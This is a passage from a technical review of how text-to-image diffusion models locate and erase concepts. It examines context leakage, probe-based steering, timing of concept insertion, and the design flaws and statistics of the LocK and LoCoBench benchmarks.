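If a scene can supply a concept, removing the concept's name from the model may not remove the concept. Fuchi and Takagi (2025) give an example in *Erasing with Precision*. An existing method had edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove Van Gogh's style, but the prompt "A painting of starry night" still produced a picture in his style. Fuchi and Takagi attribute this to how often starry nights and Van Gogh's style occur together.

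However, *The Starry Night* is also the title of one of his best-known paintings, so the phrase may act as a second name for the style. We cannot tell from a single picture whether the style came from the title or from the idea of a night sky. In another of their examples, Stable Diffusion drew the Eiffel Tower when the prompt asked only for "a landmark of Paris". The tower fits that description and the model had to draw some landmark, so this case differs slightly from drawing water with a duck.

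Fuchi and Takagi also mention that the prompt "model, an oil painting" produces a nude about 13% of the time, because oil painting is associated with nudity. This figure appears in their discussion of another benchmark and is not a result of their own experiments. The word "model" may also contribute, since artists' models often pose nude.

That benchmark, *Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024), defines a prompt's effectiveness as n/N, where n is the number of images containing the unwanted content and N is the number of seeds tried. It uses this fraction to select prompts that produce the content in at least four out of five images. For a prompt that doesn't name the concept, the fraction measures how strongly the prompt suggests it. The oil painting prompt's 13% indicates a real but fairly weak association with nudity.

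Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025), in *CRCE*, studied related names on a larger scale. For each of 20 objects, they collected other names for the object or for kinds of it, such as "Siamese cat" for "cat". They used a vision-language model to check whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the object before and after an edit meant to remove it. One of the methods they tested, ESD-x, changes only the key and value weights in cross-attention. After this edit, the object appeared in 3.3% of pictures when the prompt used its main name. When the prompt used related names held back for testing, it appeared in 39.9%, down from 91.6% before the edit.

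The edit's effect therefore depended partly on the wording. For fictional characters, the related names were less effective even in the original model, producing the character in 30.1% of pictures, compared with 7.7% after the edit. All these names refer to the concept, whereas a dark city only suggests Batman. Gotham City, his fictional home, is in between, because it names a place but probably appears in captions mostly alongside him.

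Researchers cannot rely on similar word vectors to find the phrases that produce a concept without naming it. In CLIP's text space, Xue and colleagues found that "dog" is closer to "cat" (a distance of 0.419) than to "guide dog" (0.539). A phrase could therefore be far from "Batman" in this space and still lead the model to draw him.

### Choices that the prompt leaves open

Details that the prompt leaves open may also arise in different layers than named concepts do. Zaleska and colleagues compared cross-attention, which brings in information from the prompt, with self-attention, which passes information between image positions. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they averaged each layer's activations over the image and trained a separate probe for each layer and denoising step. The probes predicted the gender of the person in the finished picture more accurately from self-attention than from cross-attention,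 especially near the middle of the U-Net.

In their explanation, the random noise might leave a hint of a hairstyle in one part of the early image and a hint of lipstick in another. Self-attention lets these parts exchange information until they form one consistent person.

The difference in accuracy is partly expected. For the prompt "a photo of a person", the value vectors in cross-attention are the same whether the image shows a man or a woman, and only their weights can differ. The probes therefore suggest that cross-attention carries little information about gender in this case, but they do not suggest that self-attention determines the gender.

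To test this, the researchers steered the model by shifting a layer's activations along the direction the probe had learned, much as Baek and colleagues did with key vectors in FLUX. In their main experiments, they steered only after the first 15 denoising steps, when the probes had become more accurate, and only at a few self-attention layers chosen for each attribute. They also tried fine-tuning the weights of selected layers.

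The table shows the fairness discrepancy, the distance between the mix of people a model generates and a target mix. If the target is an even split between two genders, the original value of 0.564 corresponds to about a 90:10 split, and 0.085 to about 56:44.

| Attribute | Original model | Steering, cross-attention | Steering, self-attention | Fine-tuning, cross-attention | Fine-tuning, self-attention |
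|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.365 | 0.085 | 0.535 | 0.463 |
| Age | 0.752 | 0.612 | 0.273 | 0.681 | 0.770 |
| Race | 0.558 | 0.428 | 0.298 | 0.449 | 0.524 |

Steering worked better in self-attention for all three attributes. Fine-tuning self-attention worked better only for gender, and it made the mix of ages slightly worse than in the original model. This might be because the fine-tuning used pairs such as "a face of a doctor" with a picture of a young doctor. The model then has to learn what the word "doctor" should produce, and words enter the model through cross-attention.

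Zaleska and colleagues' main steering results were 0.087 for gender, 0.133 for age and 0.266 for race. They describe their results as better than the existing state of the art, but earlier methods in their comparison scored lower, which is better, in all three categories. DiffLens reached 0.046 for gender and 0.049 for age, and Latent Direction reached 0.175 for race. Zaleska and colleagues' pictures matched the prompts slightly better than those from all five earlier methods they compared, as measured by CLIP.

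They also tested larger models. In SD-XL, they used the prompt "a photo of the USA president" and steered 100 pictures towards Barack Obama. Steering the 20 best of the 70 self-attention layers succeeded in 83% of pictures, compared with 51% for 20 random layers. Steering all 70 succeeded in 91% but changed the rest of the picture more. The prompt sometimes produces Obama without steering, so some of the successes in each group may not be due to it.

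In FLUX, steering 10 selected layers toward women raised their share from 61% to 98%, and steering toward men raised theirs from 39% to 95%. The method therefore works on a different architecture, but FLUX has no separate self-attention and cross-attention, so we cannot tell from this result which of them matters.

### Two ways into the picture

Zaleska and colleagues also argue that the model uses a different mechanism for details it fills in than for details the prompt names. They trained probes on the model's activations as it generated images of men, to tell whether the prompt was "a photo of a person" or "a photo of a man". They did the same for other attributes, and test accuracy ranged from 56.8% for a sad person to 88.9% for a younger person, compared with 50% for guessing.

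This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two prompts differ by a word, which could leave a trace in the activations even if the model drew the man the same way both times. Another of their experiments suggests that the two cases have a lot in common. Steering directions learned from the vague prompts gave a gender discrepancy of 0.089, and those learned from the specific prompts gave 0.087. A direction learned from prompts that ask for a man or a woman evidently also works on people whose gender the prompt left open.

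One possible explanation for both results is that a concept can either come from the prompt through cross-attention or develop from the image through self-attention, and then pass through many of the same layers in both cases.

If this is true of Batman, some methods for locating him cover only the first way. LocoGen does not test the self-attention layers. Contribution scores can be measured only for a token, and the prompt "a character on a rooftop above a dark city" has no token for Batman. If the model drew him because of the rooftop and the darkness, both analyses might miss the layers responsible.

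Gender is an imperfect stand-in for Batman, though, because almost any picture of a person suggests a gender, while few pictures of rooftops include Batman. The example of "howling" and the moon also suggests that unnamed things can enter through the text, so cross-attention could bring in Batman through the words "dark city". An experimenter could test this by letting the dark city form and then changing the words to "a sunny city" in cross-attention. If the cape still appeared, it probably came from the image.

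### When a concept becomes fixed

The result of such a test would depend on when the prompt changed. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) studied this timing in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*. They begin with a base prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", then switch partway through to a prompt that adds a concept, such as "a realistic photo of an old person", and continue from the same unfinished image. A vision-language model then checks whether the person in the final picture is old.

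They repeat this for every possible switching point, with 100 seeds each. Concept insertion success is the share of pictures that contain the concept. Their time scale, τ, runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image. The main summary value, τ₅₀, is the latest point at which switching still produces the concept in half of the pictures, so a low value means the concept can be added late.

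The researchers tested about 800 combinations of concept and context in five models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, SD-XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-α and FLUX.1-dev. Style, weather, season and time of day had to be in the prompt early. Age and gender could usually be added until around the middle of generation, and accessories even later. In SD-XL, τ₅₀ for accessories was 0.41, so they could still be added after about 24 of the 40 steps.

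How late a concept could be added also depended on the scene. In SD-XL, scrubs could be added later in a hospital than in a street, while a suit could be added later in the street. A baby could be added later at a playground than at a bus stop, and a teenager could be added later at the bus stop. Sammani and colleagues say that an unusual concept "locks in" earlier, but what becomes fixed is a picture without it. After a certain point, a person in the street will be wearing something other than scrubs, even if the new prompt asks for scrubs.

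This may be because the unfinished person in the hospital already has loose, plain clothes that the remaining steps can turn into scrubs. How the researchers prepared their pictures could also contribute. They discarded seeds for which the base prompt already produced the concept and, if too few seeds remained, steered the early steps away from the concept. Scrubs are presumably common in pictures of hospitals, so this preparation would affect the hospital seeds more than the street seeds.

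The vision-language model could also be more likely to label the same clothing as scrubs when the scene is a hospital. Four such models gave similar results in a check on animals, but they may all have learned the same associations.

The need to discard seeds shows that a base prompt is not always neutral. The researchers found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 tends to draw mountains when the prompt is only "a realistic photo of a landscape".

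They also tried the reverse switch, from a prompt that names a concept to one that doesn't. Removal usually stopped working earlier in the process than insertion did. If the prompt has named Batman for long enough, removing his name no longer removes him from the result, because he is already in the unfinished image.

A named concept can also determine the scene. When Huberman and colleagues prompted FLUX with "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the first steps produced night and a moon. They then started with a prompt for a dog and a bird, and switched to the full prompt in later steps. The scene stayed in daylight, and the animals became a wolf and a bat.

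The researchers automated this by having a language model write up to three prompts for successive stages. On 100 difficult prompts, this raised FLUX's average score for following the prompt from 44.3 to 62.1, on a scale from 20 to 100. Some of these prompts were difficult for reasons other than association (one described a glove with six fingers), so we can't tell from the scores how much of the problem association causes. But the improvement suggests that an early choice of scene can prevent the model from drawing what the rest of the prompt describes.

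### Mistaking the scene for the concept

These associations can make a part of the model that builds the scene look like a part that holds the concept. Suppose that in "the Batman walking through a desert", one block uses his name mainly to darken the sky. The name contributes a lot in that block, so the block ranks highly. Giving the block the neutral prompt makes the sky brighter. The CLIP score for "Batman" may fall even if his costume hasn't changed, because CLIP also learned from captioned pictures and may associate him with darkness. Both the ranking and the swap would then seem to confirm that the block holds Batman.

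An edit aimed at one concept can also damage the rest of the scene. In an example from Ren and colleagues, the prompt describes Iron Man watching fireworks by a lake at night. A removal method erased both Iron Man and the fireworks. One picture cannot show whether the model associated the two or the edit was too broad.

The opposite error, underestimating a swap's effect, occurs when the scene itself brings the concept back. Suppose a prompt about Batman in a dark city produces him in 95 of 100 pictures, and the neutral prompt, which doesn't name him, produces him in 30. Only the other 65 pictures depended on his name. If he still appears in 45 pictures after a swap in selected blocks, the swap removed him from 50 of those 65, or 77%. Measuring against all 95 pictures would give only 53%.

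In a desert, the same swap might reduce the number of pictures with Batman from 90 to 20. If the neutral prompt never produces Batman there, the swap removed him from 70 of 90 pictures, or 78%. The blocks would matter about equally in both settings, even though the swap seemed much less effective in the city.

This correction requires only some extra pictures from the neutral prompt, but it assumes that the name and the scene act separately. They may not, because his name could make the city darker in the early steps, and the darker city could help produce him after the name is removed.

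## Building a benchmark that separates concept from context

A dark city can suggest Batman without naming him, so a single prompt about Batman in a city cannot show how much of a measurement is due to his name. Researchers need many prompts, with the same concept in different settings and the same settings with and without the concept. Two datasets, LocK and LoCoBench, are designed to provide these for large numbers of concepts.

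### LocK and LoCoBench

Zarei and colleagues built LocK in 2025 for their work on diffusion transformers. Its six categories include artists, animals and copyrighted characters. Together they contain 62,400 prompts and 1,279 entities, which are individual concepts such as Van Gogh or Batman.

Jiang and colleagues followed in 2026 with LoCoBench, built for next-scale models. It has ten categories, 1,467 entities and 66,030 prompts. They sampled the artists from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of visual art. For the other categories, they gave large language models such as GPT-4o a few examples and asked for lists of visually distinctive concepts. GPT-4o also wrote the prompts, varying the background, lighting, camera angle and what the subject is doing.

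| Category | Example | Placeholder | Entities | Training prompts | Evaluation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | a buffalo | "an animal" | 150 | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Artists | A.Y. Jackson | "a painting" | 516 | 10,320 | 15,480 |
| Brands | Nike | "a product" | 100 | 2,100 | 2,000 |
| Celebrities | Taylor Swift | "a person" | 120 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| Copyrighted characters | Harry Potter | "a character" | 120 | 2,400 | 3,600 |
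| Places | the Pyramids of Giza | "a place" | 120 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Safety | a topless woman | "a person" | 65 | 650 | 1,300 |
| Styles | origami style | "a scene" | 80 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| Substances | morphine | "an object" | 106 | 1,060 | 2,120 |
| Weapons | a sniper rifle | "an object" | 90 | 2,700 | 1,800 |
| Total | | | 1,467 | 28,230 | 37,800 |

These counts appear to cover only the concept prompts, because celebrities average 25 evaluation prompts each, and an odd number cannot be split into pairs. A researcher can produce the neutral prompts by replacing each name with its placeholder.

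LoCoBench has only about 6% more prompts than LocK, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as substantially larger than earlier datasets for locating and editing knowledge. The bigger improvement is in how LoCoBench distributes its prompts.

### Averages that mostly describe artists

Artists make up about 89% of LocK's prompts, which leaves roughly 7,000 for the other five categories. In LoCoBench, artists make up 39%, and the other nine categories have 40,230 prompts, about six times as many as the non-artist categories in LocK. LoCoBench therefore adds much more for anyone studying characters or animals than a reader would expect from the total prompt counts.

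Even a share of 39% can affect the results. A pooled average weights every prompt equally, whereas a category average computes a result for each category and then weights the categories equally. Suppose a method removes 40% of artists' styles and 80% of the concepts in every other category, on both datasets.

| Dataset | Artists' share of prompts | Pooled average | Category average |
|---|---|---|---|
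| LocK | 89% | 44% | 73% |
| LoCoBench | 39% | 64% | 76% |

The method's results for artists are the same on both benchmarks, and so are its results for everything else, but its pooled average is much better on LoCoBench.

In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues report averages over 500 LoCoBench prompts without giving the mix of categories. If they drew these at random from the evaluation set, about 205 would name artists and about 17 would belong to the safety category. A method could fail on every safety prompt and its average would drop by just over three percentage points.

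The imbalance can also affect which settings a researcher chooses for a method. Four blocks of PixArt-α were enough for most artists, so a researcher who chose the number of blocks by a pooled average over LocK might settle on about four, even if that worked badly for animals.

The category average also has problems. LoCoBench counts artists and styles separately, so visual style receives a fifth of the total weight. One failure among the 65 safety concepts also changes the average as much as about eight failures among the artists. The simplest solution is to publish the result for each category, so that readers can choose weights that suit their purpose.

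LoCoBench also has 10 training prompts for each place, safety concept and substance, but 30 for each style and weapon. If scores vary equally from prompt to prompt in both groups, an average over 10 prompts has about 1.7 times the random error of an average over 30. A map for the Eiffel Tower could therefore look less stable than a map for origami, even if the model handles both with the same consistency.

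### What pairs and varied settings control

Each neutral prompt repeats the whole setting of its concept prompt. If the concept prompt describes Batman walking in a snowy forest, comparing the two prompts controls for the snow, the trees and the walking without anyone having to list them.

Varied settings guard against a result that holds only in forests. Averaging over 20 settings reduces the influence of any one of them, but it does not remove the effect of a feature that many of them share. Suppose 12 of Batman's 20 prompts take place at night, and night adds 5 to a block's score. Night then adds 3 to the average. It would still add 3 if 1,200 of 2,000 prompts took place at night, because adding prompts averages out only the random differences between them.

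Held-out prompts test whether a location works beyond the prompts used to find it. If a researcher selects blocks with 20 prompts and the swap also works on 30 new ones, the location is not specific to the first 20. But GPT-4o wrote both sets, so if it often put Batman on rooftops in the training prompts, it probably did so in the evaluation prompts too. A location that partly reflects rooftops would then pass the test. A stricter split would reserve whole types of setting for evaluation, such as all scenes at night.

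It is also unclear how strictly Jiang and colleagues kept the two sets apart. They do not say which set they used to compute their localisation maps. One of their tests compares 20 prompts for the Eiffel Tower, but each place has only 10 training prompts, so they must have used evaluation prompts or written new ones.

The range of categories shows whether a method works for concepts that appear in different ways, from an artist's style, which affects the whole canvas, to a logo, which may cover only a few patches. But it doesn't separate a particular concept from its usual setting.

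### Settings written for one concept at a time

Jiang and colleagues claim in their introduction that "rigorous prompt shuffling" eliminates context bias. Their description of how they built the dataset does not mention shuffling, so we do not know what they shuffled. Reordering the prompts would make no difference, because an average does not depend on order. Shuffling would help if it meant reassigning the settings at random, so that Batman might receive a setting written for a giraffe.

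The procedure they do describe could have the opposite effect. They asked GPT-4o to write prompts for each entity, and GPT-4o has learned associations of its own. Its prompts for Nike, for example, may use the settings in which people usually see Nike, so the dataset could contain some of the associations it was supposed to remove.

The examples include both typical and unrelated settings. Nike appears in a magazine advertisement and Coca-Cola on shiny packaging film. Among the copyrighted characters, one prompt has a backdrop in the style of a film poster, a common setting for film characters, while another takes place in zero gravity, an uncommon one. One of the artist prompts describes a double-decker bus on a wet street, an unusual subject for most painters.

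Two examples per category are too few to estimate how common the typical settings are. Jiang and colleagues have promised to release the data, which would make this easy to check. A researcher could delete the concept's name from every prompt and train a text classifier to guess it from the setting. For the 150 animals, random guessing would be right about 0.7% of the time, so much higher accuracy on held-out prompts would show that the settings contain information about the animals. If every setting appeared equally often with every animal, the classifier should do no better than chance.

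The examples also have a similar form. In six of the ten categories, they begin with the concept's name, followed by a comma and a description. This order keeps the description out of the name's vector in a CLIP text encoder, but not in Infinity's T5 encoder. The results may differ for prompts that name the concept at the end.

The same content is sometimes a concept in one category and context in another. For example, one animal prompt asks for a buffalo made of folded paper, while "origami style" is a concept in the styles category. The locations found for buffaloes and origami may then overlap only because the prompt contains both. The simplest solution is to keep folded paper out of the animal prompts, or at least to label it as a second concept.

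Finally, Jiang and colleagues do not report checking whether the models can draw all 1,467 entities. A.Y. Jackson was a Canadian landscape painter, but a model that has not learned this might just draw a man. The map for his name would then show where the model processes an unfamiliar name rather than where it produces his style. Basu and colleagues reduced this risk by dropping types of caption that Stable Diffusion often got wrong.

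### What each placeholder removes

The choice of placeholder determines what counts as the concept. Replacing "Batman" with "a character" removes only what is specific to Batman, but replacing "a sniper rifle" with "an object" removes much more. The prompt no longer suggests a weapon, a long metal shape or something for a person to hold, so the comparison covers everything that makes the rifle a gun. If weapons seemed to depend on more blocks than characters do, the placeholder could be the reason.

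Other placeholders raise similar problems. Replacing "a topless woman" with "a person" removes her gender as well as the nudity, so some of the selected blocks may help draw gender. "A painting" is a fairly close match for an artist, because it keeps the medium and removes only the artist's style. "A scene" is a looser match for origami style, because it removes the paper too. For Nike, "a product" may remove both the logo and the shoe. An operator who wants shoes without the logo would learn more by using "a sports shoe" as the placeholder.

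One of the morphine prompts also mentions a ceramic mug. After the replacement, the prompt asks for "an object" and describes a mug, so the model might draw only the mug. Nothing in the neutral picture would then correspond to the morphine.

Jiang and colleagues use two placeholders for Batman, "a person" when they introduce the pairs and "a character" in their appendix. "A character" might produce someone in a costume, so part of the response to costumes would appear in both prompts and cancel out. "A person" in a snowy forest is more likely to be a hiker, so all of the response to costumes would count towards Batman. Jiang and colleagues do not report how much the choice of placeholder affects the location.

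A researcher could measure this by making the placeholder more general in stages. Suppose that one block gives the following invented scores in the same scene:

| Phrase in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| "a sniper rifle" | 10 |
| "a rifle" | 9 |
| "a weapon" | 6 |
| "an object" | 2 |

Subtracting the score for "an object" would attribute 8 units to the sniper rifle. But only 1 unit distinguishes it from other rifles, so this block mostly responds to rifles and weapons in general. An operator who wants to remove all weapons might still choose this block, but it would be a poor choice for removing only sniper rifles.

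### A two-by-two example

Neutral prompts can correct a score for context only if the score includes them, but both teams use them only for the swap. The invented scores below show how leaving them out can change the ranking of two blocks.

| Block | Subject | City | Beach | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Batman | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| A | a character | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | Batman | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B | a character | 1 | 1 | 1 |

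Ranking by the concept prompts alone puts block A first, with an average score of 8 against block B's 7. Subtracting the neutral scores reverses the order. Block A scores 5 points above neutral for Batman in the city and 3 on the beach, an average of 4, while block B scores 6 above neutral in both places. Block B is therefore more specific to Batman, and its advantage does not depend on the setting. A researcher who used the first ranking and tested only the top block would swap the prompt in block A and might never examine block B.

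The difference between 5 and 3 in block A also contains information. If the city simply added the same amount to the score of any subject, Batman's advantage would be equal in both settings. Instead, the city raises his score by 4 and the generic character's by only 2. Statisticians call this remaining difference of 2 an interaction, and they describe the scores with the following model:

score(i, j) = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ

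Here μ is the average of all the scores, αᵢ is the effect of concept i, βⱼ is the effect of context j, and γᵢⱼ is the interaction between them. The α terms sum to zero, as do the β terms, and the γ terms sum to zero for each concept and each context.

For block A, μ is 6. The concept effect is +2 for Batman and −2 for "a character", and the context effect is +1.5 for the city and −1.5 for the beach. Without an interaction, Batman in the city would score 6 + 2 + 1.5 = 9.5. The actual score is 10, so the interaction term is +0.5. It is also +0.5 for the character on the beach, and −0.5 for Batman on the beach and the character in the city.

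Subtracting the neutral score in the same setting removes μ and β, but not the interaction γ. The interaction might arise because the text encoder has mixed some of the city into the vector for "Batman", or because the model really makes more use of his name in a city. These scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Reporting only the average of 4 would hide that the block's response to Batman depends on the setting.

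Whether there is an interaction can also depend on whether the researcher compares the scores by ratio or by difference. In block A, Batman scores twice as much as the generic character in both settings, so comparing ratios shows no interaction, whereas comparing differences shows an interaction of 2. It is best to choose the method before looking at the results.

Reversals are stronger evidence of an interaction. Sammani and colleagues found one in SD-XL, where the playground came later than the bus stop for adding a baby but earlier for adding a teenager. A model with only concept and context effects would put the two settings in the same order for both ages. Changing the scale cannot remove the reversal if it preserves the order of the values, so a reversal that is not due to chance is an interaction on any such scale.

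Real localisation scores are lengths of vectors, so subtracting one score from another can miss a difference in direction. Suppose the vectors for "Batman" and "a character" both have a length of 5 but are perpendicular. Subtracting their lengths gives zero, but the difference between the vectors has a length of about 7. A researcher should therefore subtract the vectors before taking the length, at least when the two runs have comparable image positions.

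### Why every concept needs the same settings

The same model shows what happens when concepts appear in different settings. The average score for concept i is:

average(i) = μ + αᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (βⱼ + γᵢⱼ)

The weight wᵢⱼ is the share of the concept's prompts that use context j. If two concepts have the same weights, the context effects β contribute equally to both averages and cancel when the averages are compared. Otherwise, part of the difference between the concepts will be due to context.

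Suppose Batman and a mermaid each score 8 in a city and 4 on a beach. Nine of Batman's ten prompts are set in the city, and nine of the mermaid's ten are set on the beach. Batman's average is 7.6 and the mermaid's is 4.4, so the block appears to respond more to Batman. If each character had five prompts in each setting, both averages would be 6.

Subtracting neutral prompts would solve the problem in this example, because it removes the context effects even when the settings differ. But it does not remove interactions. In block A above, Batman's advantage is 4 if his prompts are evenly split between the city and the beach. It rises to 4.8 if nine out of ten are set in the city, even though the block hasn't changed. Comparing his advantage with another character's would be fair only if both characters' prompts had the same mix of settings.

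A crossed design puts every concept in every setting. Basu and colleagues' set of 24 objects in seven locations is a small example. Sammani and colleagues place each concept in eight contexts and compare concepts of the same type within the same context.

A crossed version of LoCoBench, with all 1,467 entities in the same 20 settings, would take 29,340 prompts, about 4% more than the present training set. It would also need far fewer neutral prompts. Each of the 28,230 current training prompts has a separate setting, so each needs a separate neutral prompt. In the crossed version, 160 neutral prompts would be enough for every entity, because the ten categories share eight placeholders and each placeholder would appear once in each of the 20 settings.

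Few settings suit all ten categories. Waiting for a train, for example, works for Taylor Swift but not for the Pyramids of Giza. Using 20 settings for each category would avoid most of these problems and still require only 200 neutral prompts. Researchers could then fairly compare Batman with other characters, but not with concepts from other categories, such as the pyramids.

Even within a category, the model may fail to draw unusual combinations, such as a giraffe in a living room. Leaving out only the failures would undo the balance. If the model failed mostly on indoor giraffes, the remaining giraffe prompts would be mostly outdoor ones, while the cat prompts would still be evenly split. It would be safer to remove that setting for all the animals, or to keep it and report the failures separately.

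Each combination also needs several seeds, because otherwise chance differences between pictures can look like interactions. Sammani and colleagues tested up to 1,000 seeds with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and found that using more than 100 added little stability. They also distinguish uncertainty due to seeds from variation between contexts. With 100 seeds in each of eight contexts, a researcher has 800 pictures of a concept but still only eight contexts, and a ninth could give a different result.

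They checked separately whether the wording of the prompts affected the results. For three types of concept, they wrote five versions of the prompt without the concept, such as "an image of a park" and "a photo of a park". The success rates shifted slightly, but the overall timing stayed the same. LoCoBench would benefit from a similar test with several placeholders for each category.

If a fully crossed design would require too many images, researchers can assign settings at random. Each concept might receive 20 settings from a shared pool of several hundred. On average, no concept would have more night scenes than another, although small differences would remain by chance. Most combinations would never occur, however, so the data would contain little information about how a particular concept interacts with a particular setting.

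### Prompts without a subject, and close neighbours

A neutral prompt, such as "a character in a dark city at night", still includes an unspecified subject, which the model may draw as the concept. A context-only prompt, such as "a dark city at night", has no such subject, so it shows whether the setting alone produces the concept. Suppose Batman appears in 2 of 100 pictures from the context-only prompt, in 30 when the prompt adds "a character", and in 95 when it names him. The model rarely adds Batman to a dark city, but it often draws an unspecified character there as him. The neutral prompt alone would not show how much Batman's appearance depends on the words "a character".

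LoCo cannot score a prompt that doesn't name the concept, so researchers would have to compare the finished pictures or measure the contribution of the whole prompt.

Sammani and colleagues use prompts of this kind for some categories. Their starting prompt is "a realistic photo of a park" for animals and "a realistic photo of an empty scene" for handmade objects. They discarded seeds that already produced the concept, but those seeds would be the most useful data for a study of context. For example, the fraction of park pictures that contain a dog would directly measure how strongly the model associates parks with dogs. The second prompt is less suitable because the word "empty" makes the model less likely to add objects.

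Near-neighbour concepts are another useful control. Superman is a closer match for Batman than the placeholder "a character" is, because both are caped superheroes with proper names. A block that responds to any famous character's name could look specific to Batman when compared with the placeholder. If it scored 10 for Batman, 9 for Superman and 5 for "a character", the small gap between Batman and Superman would reveal the mistake.

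LoCoBench's 120 characters and 150 animals probably include some similar concepts. However, Jiang and colleagues do not describe grouping these or placing them in the same settings, so differences between their scores could be due to the prompts. For fine-tuning, they ask GPT-4o for ten unrelated concepts at varying distances in meaning from the target, and train the model to leave these unchanged. This is meant to limit damage during training and does not test whether the measured location is specific to the target.

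The *AnchorDiff* dataset does contain close neighbours, but it tests where they appear in the picture rather than which blocks they depend on.

A study of one character could combine all these controls with a modest number of pictures. Each prompt would need four versions: one with Batman, one with Superman, one with "a character" and one with no subject. In 20 settings, this makes 80 prompts, or 800 pictures at ten seeds per prompt.

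## Testing whether the located parts cause the concept in every setting

After swapping the prompt in the blocks that supposedly hold Batman, a researcher still has to decide whether Batman is gone from the images. There are too many images to check by eye, so most researchers rely on automatic scores, and any bias in the scores also biases the location they find. Even an accurate score would not show whether other blocks would have worked as well, or whether the result holds in untested settings.

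### Deciding whether Batman has gone

Zarei and colleagues compute the CLIP score between the picture and the concept, and also ask LLaVA, a vision-language model, whether the concept appears. They use CSD for artistic styles, where they consider the other two measures less reliable. Jiang and colleagues rely mostly on CLIP, but they check for unsafe content with NudeNet, which detects nudity, and Q16, which they use for violence.

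CLIP scores the whole picture, so if it associates Batman with darkness, a dark sky can raise the score for "Batman". Neither team measured how large this effect is. The invented CLIP scores below show how it could mislead.

| Figure in the picture | Dark city | Bright desert |
|---|---|---|
| Batman | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| A generic character | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Suppose a swap makes the dark city as bright as the desert but leaves Batman's costume unchanged. The score falls from 0.28 to about 0.24, so a failed removal looks like a partial success. If a second swap removes the costume but leaves the city dark, the score falls only to 0.20. A researcher who had chosen a cut-off of 0.18 based on desert pictures would wrongly record this as a failure.

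Comparing each picture with one from the neutral prompt in the same scene would avoid the second mistake, because the score in that city isn't expected to fall below 0.20. To fully avoid the first mistake, the researcher would still need a measure of the costume itself, such as a detector trained on Batman in many settings.

Questioning a vision-language model has a similar weakness, since the scene may influence its answer. A yes-or-no answer also can't distinguish Batman from Batman without his cowl. Detectors count a figure only if its score passes a threshold, which Jiang and colleagues set at 0.6 for NudeNet. A figure whose score falls from 0.65 to 0.55 is no longer counted, even if the picture has hardly changed.

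A detector also misses everything it was not built to find. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison of removal methods on Infinity, a method called CAT ranked best by detector count, with only 25 nudity detections. But they found that it often achieved this by drawing generic clothed figures regardless of the prompt. Its CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 31.40 to 13.09 (on a scale 100 times that of the scores above).

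### A threshold with an unclear direction

For artistic styles, Zarei and colleagues increased the number of swapped blocks until the style disappeared, which they defined as a CSD value above 0.82. They chose this value because it corresponds to leaving the artist out of the prompt, so the threshold has a clear meaning, unlike a fall in CLIP score.

However, they describe the value as a distance from images made without the style. That distance should fall when a picture loses Van Gogh's style. The rule makes sense only if the value is a similarity to the images without the style, or a distance from the original images with it.

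In experiments by Zarei and colleagues, the styles of James Turrell and Patrick Caulfield disappeared after swaps in very few blocks, while Monet's and Van Gogh's took many more. They gave GPT-4o the lists of artists, grouped by number of blocks, and the explanation it generated was that abstract, simple styles may need fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones.

If the value is a distance from the original images, Monet's high number may have another explanation. A model asked for "a painting" may well draw something closer to a Monet than to a work by Turrell, who works with light. Removing Monet's style would then change the picture less, so it would take more blocks to reach the same distance. If the value is instead a similarity to images without the style, this closeness would mean Monet needed fewer blocks, and his high number would be more convincing.

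### Random and lowest-ranked positions

A fall in the score means little unless it is compared with the effect of the same intervention elsewhere in the model. Jiang and colleagues therefore intervened on three sets of positions, each containing 5% of the total, and averaged the results over 500 prompts from LoCoBench. They do not define the two CLIP scores, but the target score presumably compares the picture with the concept, and the background score compares it with the rest of the prompt. The table shows the results for Infinity.

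| Positions changed | Target CLIP score | Background CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Lowest-ranked 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Highest-ranked 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

The highest-ranked positions lowered the target score by 0.099, about three times as much as the random ones. The random positions lowered the background score by 0.048, more than they lowered the target score, so much of their effect was probably general damage to the picture. In HunyuanImage 3.0, random positions again lowered the background score, from 0.320 to 0.271, while the highest-ranked positions left it at 0.318. The ranking clearly contains information about the concept.

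The lowest-ranked positions are a weak control. They receive almost nothing from the concept's name, so changing what happens there was very unlikely to remove Batman. This control could only detect a badly wrong ranking.

The random control has a different problem, because it draws about 97% of its positions from later scales. The first two scales contain at most 2.7% of Infinity's positions. If the early scales matter most, the random control would do badly for that reason alone. A better control would pick random positions but take the same number from each scale as LoCo does. If that worked nearly as well as LoCo, the choice of scale would matter much more than the choice of layer and position. A second control could also match the number from each layer.

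It is also unclear whether the intervention was the prompt swap or fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues describe these controls as a test of cause and effect, which suggests they used the swap. But when they compare LoCo with a brute-force search, they attribute the same fall from 0.284 to 0.185 to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also seems to better explain why the background score barely changed. In their nudity experiment, fine-tuning lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions only from 31.40 to 31.12, whereas the swap lowered it to 28.03.

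Fine-tuning can teach some positions to cancel a concept that other positions supply. A successful removal would then show that the selected positions are a good place to intervene, but not that the original model depended on them to generate Batman.

### What an average can hide

An average over 500 prompts can hide settings where the intervention fails. Suppose the target score is 0.284 when the concept is intact and 0.165 when it is gone. An average of 0.185 could mean that the concept became much weaker in every picture, or that it disappeared from 83% of pictures and stayed fully intact in the other 17%. If those 17% all showed dark cities, the intervention would remove Batman only where the scene does not suggest him.

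Jiang and colleagues do not report the spread of the scores or the results for separate settings. The result for the worst setting would be more informative here than a more precise average.

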